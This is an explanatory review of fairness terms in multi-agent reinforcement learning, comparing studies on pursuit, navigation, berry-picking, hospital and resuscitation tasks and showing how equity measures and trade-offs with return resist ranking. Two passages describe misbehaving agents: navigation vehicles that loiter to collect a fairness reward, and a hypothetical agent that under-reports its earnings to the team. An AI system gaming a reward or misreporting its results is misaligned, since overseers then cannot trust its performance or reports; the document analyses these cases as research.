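A fairness term can make agents more equal with no loss of performance, with a moderate loss, or by leaving every agent worse off. Aloor, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of simulated vehicles to reach separate goals after travelling similar distances. The loss was moderate, as these teams travelled on average 7 per cent further than teams trained for efficiency. The table lists this result with those of the other main studies, and its arrows point from the comparison method to the fairness method.

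| Task and method | Agents | Fairness measure | Change in equity | Change in return | Runs or test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit, Grupen and colleagues | 3 | Link between identity and catches | Fairer | None down to pursuer speed 0.8, then large losses | 5 runs |
| Navigation, Aloor and colleagues | 3 to 10 | Mean distance ÷ standard deviation | 21% higher | Distance 7% longer | 100 episodes |
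| Berry picking, La Malfa and colleagues | Two groups | Reward gap between groups | Up to 50–60% smaller | 53–56% lower | 1,000 episodes |
| Hospital patients, La Malfa and colleagues | 3 | Reward gap between patient groups | 6.83 → 5.31 | 106 → 69 patients a day | 500 simulated days |
| Harvest, Xu and colleagues | – | Gini coefficient | Lower | Slightly higher | – |
| CleanUp, Xu and colleagues | – | Gini coefficient | Lower | Similar, with a drop at α = 1.5 | – |
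| Resuscitation with skills, Ekpo and colleagues | 3 | Gini coefficient | 0.32 → 0.35 | Success 10% → 11% | 4 runs |
| AdaFair-MARL, target 0.85 | 3 | Jain's index | 0.33 → 0.93 | Success 83% → 86% | 5 runs |
| EcoFair-CH-MARL, against SOTO | 50 | Gini coefficient | 0.225 → 0.124 | −1,055 → −989 | 3 runs |
| FEN, ghost game | 10 | Coefficient of variation | 0.86 → 0.06 | 791 → 830 ghosts | – |
| SOTO, scheduling | 4 | Coefficient of variation | 1.64 → 0.12 | Resource in use 100% → 91% | – |
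| DECAF, Job task, against adapted FEN | 4 | Variance | 1,683 → 13 | 94.9 → 88.6 | – |
| Fair-Aurora, β = 2 | 2 | Jain's index | 0.901 → 0.876 | About 3.5 Mbit/s at every weight | 1 run per weight |

### Why the rows cannot be ranked

If the shares of four robots change from 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 4, 5, 5 and 6, the total stays at 20, but how much equity improves depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
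|---|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 0.83 | 0.98 | +18% |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.45 | 0.14 | −68% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | 0.075 | −70% |
| Variance | 5 | 0.5 | −90% |
| Min–max ratio | 0.25 | 0.67 | +167% |
| Mean ÷ standard deviation | 2.2 | 7.1 | +216% |

A 21 per cent gain in navigation therefore can't be ranked against a 45 per cent gain in shipping. The returns differ just as much, since one study counts ghosts, another successful resuscitations and a third kilometres or their equivalent. The comparison methods differ too. EcoFair-CH-MARL's row compares it with SOTO, another fairness method, so it doesn't show how much return the fleet lost to fairness.

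The last column mixes two kinds of evidence. Testing one trained policy 100 times shows how much its results vary with the starting positions, but not whether a second training run would produce a similar policy. Training runs in this field often differ a great deal.

Results at several penalty weights are more informative than one before-and-after comparison. In the earlier choice between returns of (10, 2), (6, 5) and (2, 2), a study that tested only a very heavy weight would show that equality lowers total return from 12 to 4. Testing a moderate weight as well would show that giving up the first unit of return narrows the gap between agents from 8 to 1, while giving up the other 7 units only removes the remaining gap of 1.

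Comparing methods also requires a curve. Suppose method A earns a return of 95 with a Gini coefficient of 0.3, and method B earns 90 with a coefficient of 0.2. Neither is better on both measures. But if A earns 92 with a coefficient of 0.15 at a heavier penalty weight, it beats B on both, and the apparent tie was only due to tuning. A curve can also reveal reversals, as in the Fair-Aurora tests, where equality fell at the heaviest weight.

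### Fast and slow pursuers

Grupen and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task as well as the weight. Their three pursuers earn 50 for catching the evader and lose 0.1 for every other step. The evader moves at speed 1, and the pursuers slowed from 1.2 to 0.4 over 125,000 training episodes. This made the task harder because a pursuer faster than the evader can catch it alone, but slower ones have to cut off its escape together.

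Unfairness here is how far the entropy of the distribution of catches falls below that of an even split. It is 0 bits if the three pursuers catch equally often, 0.66 if they make 80, 10 and 10 per cent of the catches, and 1.58 if one pursuer makes every catch.

Fair-E, the stricter of Grupen and colleagues' two methods, gives all the pursuers the same policy. If two pursuers swap places, their actions swap as well, a property called equivariance. Grupen and colleagues prove that this makes rewards independent of identity, provided that the pursuers are physically identical and each is equally likely to start in any position. However, the pursuers can no longer take different roles. Success fell steeply once the pursuers' speed dropped below 0.9.

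Their softer method, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own network but penalises differences in behaviour:

β × average of (1 − cos(difference in heading))

The penalty ranges from 0, when two pursuers would choose the same heading, to 2, when they would choose opposite headings. Each pursuer can reduce it by changing its own heading, so it gets much clearer feedback than it would from a shared penalty on how catches are divided. But this penalises all differences in behaviour, including useful ones.

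At pursuer speeds of 0.8 and above, Fair-ER made the team fairer with little or no loss of success. At lower speeds, heavy fairness weights reduced success considerably. With weights between 0.1 and 0.5, the pursuers stayed successful down to a speed of about 0.7 by giving up a little fairness. With a weight of 0.9 they did no better than under Fair-E, and with a weight of 1.0 they did worse during training, possibly because Fair-E pursuers share a network and pool their experience, while Fair-ER pursuers have separate networks and must each learn the task as a heavy penalty pulls their policies together.

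So the same weight can leave return intact in an easy task and severely reduce it in a hard one. The pursuers were weak because they were slow, and practice would not have made them faster, so this result doesn't necessarily support a low weight for a team that has only begun to learn. A ramp would have raised the penalty just as the task became harder.

Grupen and colleagues also trained pursuers that earned a reward only for their own catches. These pursuers did much worse as soon as they could no longer outrun the evader, whereas pursuers with a shared reward maintained their performance down to a speed of 0.5. At speeds between 0.9 and 0.6, the individually rewarded pursuers also became less equal, with only one still making catches. The others no longer earned anything and gradually lost the ability to chase.

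### Fair goals and a fairness reward

Aloor and colleagues changed two things at once, but their results let us partly separate the effects. During training, a program assigns each vehicle a goal at every step and rewards it for being close to that goal. An efficient assignment minimises the total distance, while a fair one minimises the longest trip. If one pairing of two vehicles with two goals gives trips of 1 and 8, and the other gives 5 and 5, the first is efficient and the second is fair. After training, the vehicles choose their own goals based on what they can observe.

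The second change is a reward that every vehicle receives at each step:

weight × tanh(mean distance ÷ standard deviation − threshold)

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) levels off at 1, so the reward can never exceed its weight. All the models trained with three vehicles, and the tests used up to ten in the same space. The figures are medians over 100 episodes, and higher fairness scores are better.

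| Vehicles | Fairness: efficient goals | Fair goals | Fair goals and reward | Distance: efficient goals | Fair goals | Fair goals and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.09 | 4.08 | 4.06 | 4.04 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.71 | 5.47 | 5.81 | 5.60 |
| 7 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 7.40 | 7.64 | 8.12 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 10.04 | 10.58 | 11.68 |

Most of the gain in fairness came from the fair goals, which on average raised the fairness score by 17 per cent and the total distance by 4 per cent. Adding the fairness reward raised each by another 3 per cent. With five vehicles, the reward raised fairness and shortened the distance, but with ten it lengthened the distance by 10 per cent without improving fairness.

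The headline 7 per cent increase in distance is also an average of very different results. Compared with efficient goals, the combined method shortened the distance by 1 per cent with three vehicles and lengthened it by 16 per cent with ten. Aloor and colleagues did not train a model with efficient goals and the fairness reward, so the reward's effect without fair goals remains unknown.

The extra distance in crowded spaces came partly from loitering. Suppose three vehicles have travelled 2, 4 and 6 units, which gives a fairness score of 2.4. If the first one circles for another 2 units, the score doubles to 4.9, although no other vehicle's trip gets shorter. Aloor and colleagues saw vehicles do this when their goals were hard to reach, and they attribute it to the vehicles collecting the fairness reward to make up for a delayed goal reward.

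Fairness and distance scores can look good even when many vehicles fail to reach a goal. With ten vehicles, a model trained on randomly assigned goals had the best fairness score, 1.32, but only 79 per cent of its vehicles reached a goal. With three vehicles, Aloor and colleagues' version of FEN had a travel distance of just 1.52 units, less than half that of the other models, because only a tenth of its vehicles reached a goal.

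In a second task, where the vehicles form a circle, the fairness reward had the opposite effect. With ten vehicles and fair goals alone, the success rate was 83 per cent and the total distance was 10.6. Adding the reward raised the success rate to 99 per cent and cut the distance to 6.4. Such a large shift in the other direction suggests that some of the differences come from chance in training individual models rather than from the reward.

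### Berry pickers and hospital patients

Fair-PPO reduced return much more in a berry-picking game. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer blue, and bushes of the more common colour spread faster. Some agents in each half are slow and can move only every second turn. In their 2025 preprint, La Malfa and colleagues penalised past and predicted reward gaps between slow and fast agents and compared the results with plain PPO. These are the four settings with the smallest remaining gap.

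| Remaining gap | Slow agents' reward | Fast agents' reward | Weight on past gap | Weight on predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | −53% | −56% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.26 | −50% | −52% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.29 | −47% | −47% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.29 | −44% | −45% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a sacrifice that both groups share. It is also levelling down, because the slow agents, whom the penalty was meant to help, lost about half their reward.

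The gap is an absolute difference, so it shrinks when everyone earns less, and the smaller gap may not mean that the slow agents were less disadvantaged. If fast agents earn 10 and slow agents earn 8, halving both rewards cuts the gap from 2 to 1, but slow agents still earn 80 per cent as much as fast ones. With both weights at 1, the two groups' rewards each fell by 47 per cent, so their relative position did not change. At the fairest setting, slow agents' reward rose by about 7 per cent relative to fast agents' reward.

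The agents' behaviour also suggests levelling down. When the penalty compared fast and slow agents that preferred the same colour, agents under the fairer policies spent much of their time moving about and obstructing other agents. Heavier penalty weights did not reliably bring more equality, since one of the lightest produced the smallest gap.

The 2026 version of the study adds FEN and SOTO. In the berry game, Fair-PPO and SOTO offered similar trade-offs. FEN's agents ate berries until the supply ran out. FEN had the smallest gap between fast and slow agents, but also low rewards and a much higher Gini coefficient across individuals.

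La Malfa and colleagues also built a simulated hospital in which three agents send patients to wards, assign escorts and move doctors around. Up to 300 patients arrive each day. Fairness concerns the patients, not the three agents, and some patients need help to move.

| Method | Patients treated a day | Reward gap between patients |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, weights 0.25 (past) and 0.5 (predicted) | 105.8 | 6.62 |
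| Fair-PPO, weights 0.5 (past) and 0.25 (predicted) | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

With a weight of 0.25 on the past gap and 0.5 on the predicted gap, Fair-PPO reduced the gap by 3 per cent compared with PPO and treated almost as many patients. With the weights swapped, it reduced the gap by 22 per cent but treated 35 per cent fewer patients. SOTO had a larger gap than either and treated more than twice as many patients as PPO. Patients with impaired mobility may well be better off under SOTO, but a designer who looked only at the gap would choose Fair-PPO with the swapped weights, which treats 69 people a day.

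Fairness may not have caused the drop to 69. Plain PPO has no fairness penalty, yet it treated only 63.9 patients a day in a second comparison, which groups patients by medical priority. The difference between PPO's two results is larger than the drop attributed to fairness. The penalty also made little difference to equity in the second comparison. The best Fair-PPO policy treated about as many patients as PPO (64.2 a day), and its gaps across the three priority levels added up to 18.0, against 18.7 for PPO.

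### When fairness raises the total

A fairness term can raise total return in some tasks, mostly social dilemmas, where each agent has its own reward and gains by taking more than is good for the group. Suppose two agents share an orchard. If both hold back, the trees keep producing and each agent gets a reward of 3. If only one takes all it can, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 1.

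Two agents that each maximise their own return will both grab, regardless of what the other does, and each ends up with 1. With a penalty for being ahead, weighted by β_ahead, grabbing from a restrained partner scores 4 − 4β_ahead and holding back scores 3. Once β_ahead exceeds 1/4, neither agent gains by grabbing if the other holds back. If both settle on restraint, their total return rises from 2 to 6.

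The agents may not settle on mutual restraint. If both already grab, each gets 1 and would get 0 by holding back alone, so mutual grabbing is also stable. The payoffs are also equal, so the penalty gives neither agent a reason to change. A fairness term makes restraint sustainable in this game, but something else has to lead the agents to it.

A true shared reward removes the dilemma without any fairness term. The totals are 6, 4 and 2, so an agent that maximises the total always does better by holding back. More generally, a team that maximises the total perfectly can't increase it by also pursuing equality. A fairness term can still help a team with a shared reward learn, but any such gain comes from correcting a training failure, not from changing the agents' incentives.

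In 2018, Hughes and colleagues showed that giving self-interested agents an incentive to avoid inequity can work in Cleanup and Harvest, although in Harvest the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. Xu and colleagues tested α-fairness on versions of the same two games in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents update one after another, each taking account of the changes earlier agents have just made. One version of the algorithm, α-fair HATRPO, limits how far a policy can move in each update, and the other, α-fair HAPPO, clips the change as PPO does. The comparison methods use the same kind of updates but maximise the agents' total reward.

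In Harvest, both α-fair versions collected slightly more apples than the comparison methods and had lower Gini coefficients. In CleanUp, they were also more equal but collected barely more apples. An older method with a PPO objective, from *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, matched α-fair HATRPO on both measures in Harvest and seemed better than the new algorithms in CleanUp.

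The comparison methods already maximised the total, so resolving a conflict of interest can't explain the extra apples in Harvest. Giving poorer agents more weight may have kept more of them learning. The advantage could also be chance, since the learning curves don't show how much separate runs differed. Their shaded bands mark the highest and lowest values in a moving window of 100 points, which shows only how much performance fluctuated during training.

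Xu and colleagues tested α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Higher values generally made returns more equal, except for α-fair HAPPO at 1.5 in Harvest, which they attribute to difficult tuning. In CleanUp, the same setting caused large drops in the number of apples during training. The drops come from the updates, not from the welfare function, which increases with every agent's return. With returns of 10 and 2, raising α from 1 to 1.5 increases the relative weight of the poorer agent's gains from 5 to about 11, so the team's learning depends even more on its worst-performing agent.

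The mathematics of the method supports this. The method guarantees steady improvement only when an update's estimated gain exceeds a constant times the change in policy. Part of that constant is proportional to α/ν^(1+α), where ν is a small number that keeps returns above zero. If ν is 0.1, this factor grows from 100 at α = 1 to 474 at α = 1.5, so an update that is safe at α = 1 may be far too large at α = 1.5. Xu and colleagues found that smaller updates solved part of the problem.

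### Equal work without a fairness term

The learning algorithm can also affect the division of work, even when the reward has no fairness term. In the study that introduced FairSkillMARL, a method for skill-aligned fairness, Ekpo and colleagues trained teams of three agents to resuscitate a simulated patient. Without a fairness penalty, MAPPO shared the work evenly. QMIX, VDN and IQL, which choose actions by estimating how much return each will bring, left some agents with far more work than others. VDN is simpler than QMIX and adds up the agents' estimates, while in IQL each agent learns alone.

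Ekpo and colleagues graphed the division of work in a setting without energy limits. MAPPO rarely completed the task there, which suggests a less flattering explanation. In the other setting, chest compressions use up an agent's energy.

| Team, chest compressions | MAPPO, no energy limit | VDN, no energy limit | MAPPO, energy limit | VDN, energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skills | 15% | 85% | 70% | 84% |
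| Specialists who can do every task | 2% | 79% | 97% | 78% |
| Specialists who need each other | 2% | 70% | 57% | 85% |

MAPPO's agents trained for ten times as many steps as VDN's, but without an energy limit they may have been equal mainly because they accomplished so little. Ekpo and colleagues report that MAPPO's work stayed balanced with the energy limit, where it often succeeded. That is better evidence for the algorithm, but the limit forces agents to take turns. A compression uses 3 units of energy and a step without one restores 1, so an agent with no energy left has to rest for three steps before it can press again.

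The balance between workload and skill within the penalty had a clearer effect than the penalty's overall weight. With that weight fixed at 1, the researchers shifted the emphasis from skill to workload.

| Part of the penalty on workload | Gini coefficient | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 13% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 5% |

Agents shared work more evenly as the penalty put more weight on workload. Success was highest when the penalty considered both workload and skill, perhaps because a team that ignores skill gives tasks to agents that do them slowly. Each setting had only four runs and success was rare, so the results are weak evidence for which exact mixture is best.

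### Equal averages, unequal episodes

Average shares can hide inequality within individual episodes. In one series of Ekpo and colleagues' runs without a fairness incentive, the three agents did 33, 37 and 30 per cent of the tasks. Those shares have a Gini coefficient of 0.04, but the reported coefficient was 0.27. An episode in which the agents complete 3, 1 and 1 tasks has a coefficient of 0.27. If a different agent does the extra work each time, the average shares are nearly equal.

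The averages also combine four training runs, and a different agent may have been overworked throughout each one. Calculating the coefficient from each run's average shares, and again from each episode separately, would distinguish rotation within a run from a permanent imbalance that differs between runs.

Even Grupen and colleagues' fairest pursuers can have episodes that are as unequal as possible. When a single pursuer catches the evader, it gets the whole individual reward and the other two get none. Fair-E equalises only the pursuers' chances of making the catch. Aloor and colleagues measure inequality within each episode, which is a better model for patients who visit a hospital once.

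Xu and colleagues' α-fair objective has the same limitation, because it scores expected returns. A penalty calculated for each episode would avoid this but would also discourage turn-taking across episodes.

### Free-riders

A fair team's return can also look good in training and then fall when the team meets an outsider. In the orchard game, an agent's vulnerability depends on its objective. The table gives the best response of an agent that knows what the other will do.

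| What the agent maximises | If the other holds back | If the other grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Its own return | Grab | Grab |
| Total return | Hold back | Hold back |
| Its own return minus a penalty for being ahead, weight above 1/4 | Hold back | Grab |
| Total return minus β × gap, β above 1/2 | Hold back | Grab |
| Sum of logarithms, with 0.1 added to each return | Hold back | Grab |

An agent that maximizes only the total payoff is the easiest to exploit. It holds back even against a partner that always grabs, because holding back yields a total of 4 and grabbing yields 2, but the partner gets all 4. Penalizing inequality as well offers some protection, because the agent then grabs in return and each gets 1.

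That protection requires the agent to notice what its partner is doing and to have learned a response. Agents that train only with fair partners rarely encounter grabbing once restraint is established. Their policies usually stop changing after training, so they may keep holding back against a free-rider even though a different response would score better under their objective. Training with some selfish partners would give them practice, but might make them grab too readily when a fair partner makes a mistake.

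Methods that help whoever has least also create an opportunity for agents to gain by under-reporting their earnings. In FEN, agents exchange running averages to estimate the team's mean. If four agents each earn 5 and one of them reports 1, the others estimate a mean of 4 and conclude that they are 25 per cent above average. Leaving out the constant c, each of these agents' fair-efficient reward is 50 with the true mean and about 11 with the false one. Controllers that have learned to avoid being above the mean could then leave resources to the agent that lied, even though it earned as much as the others.
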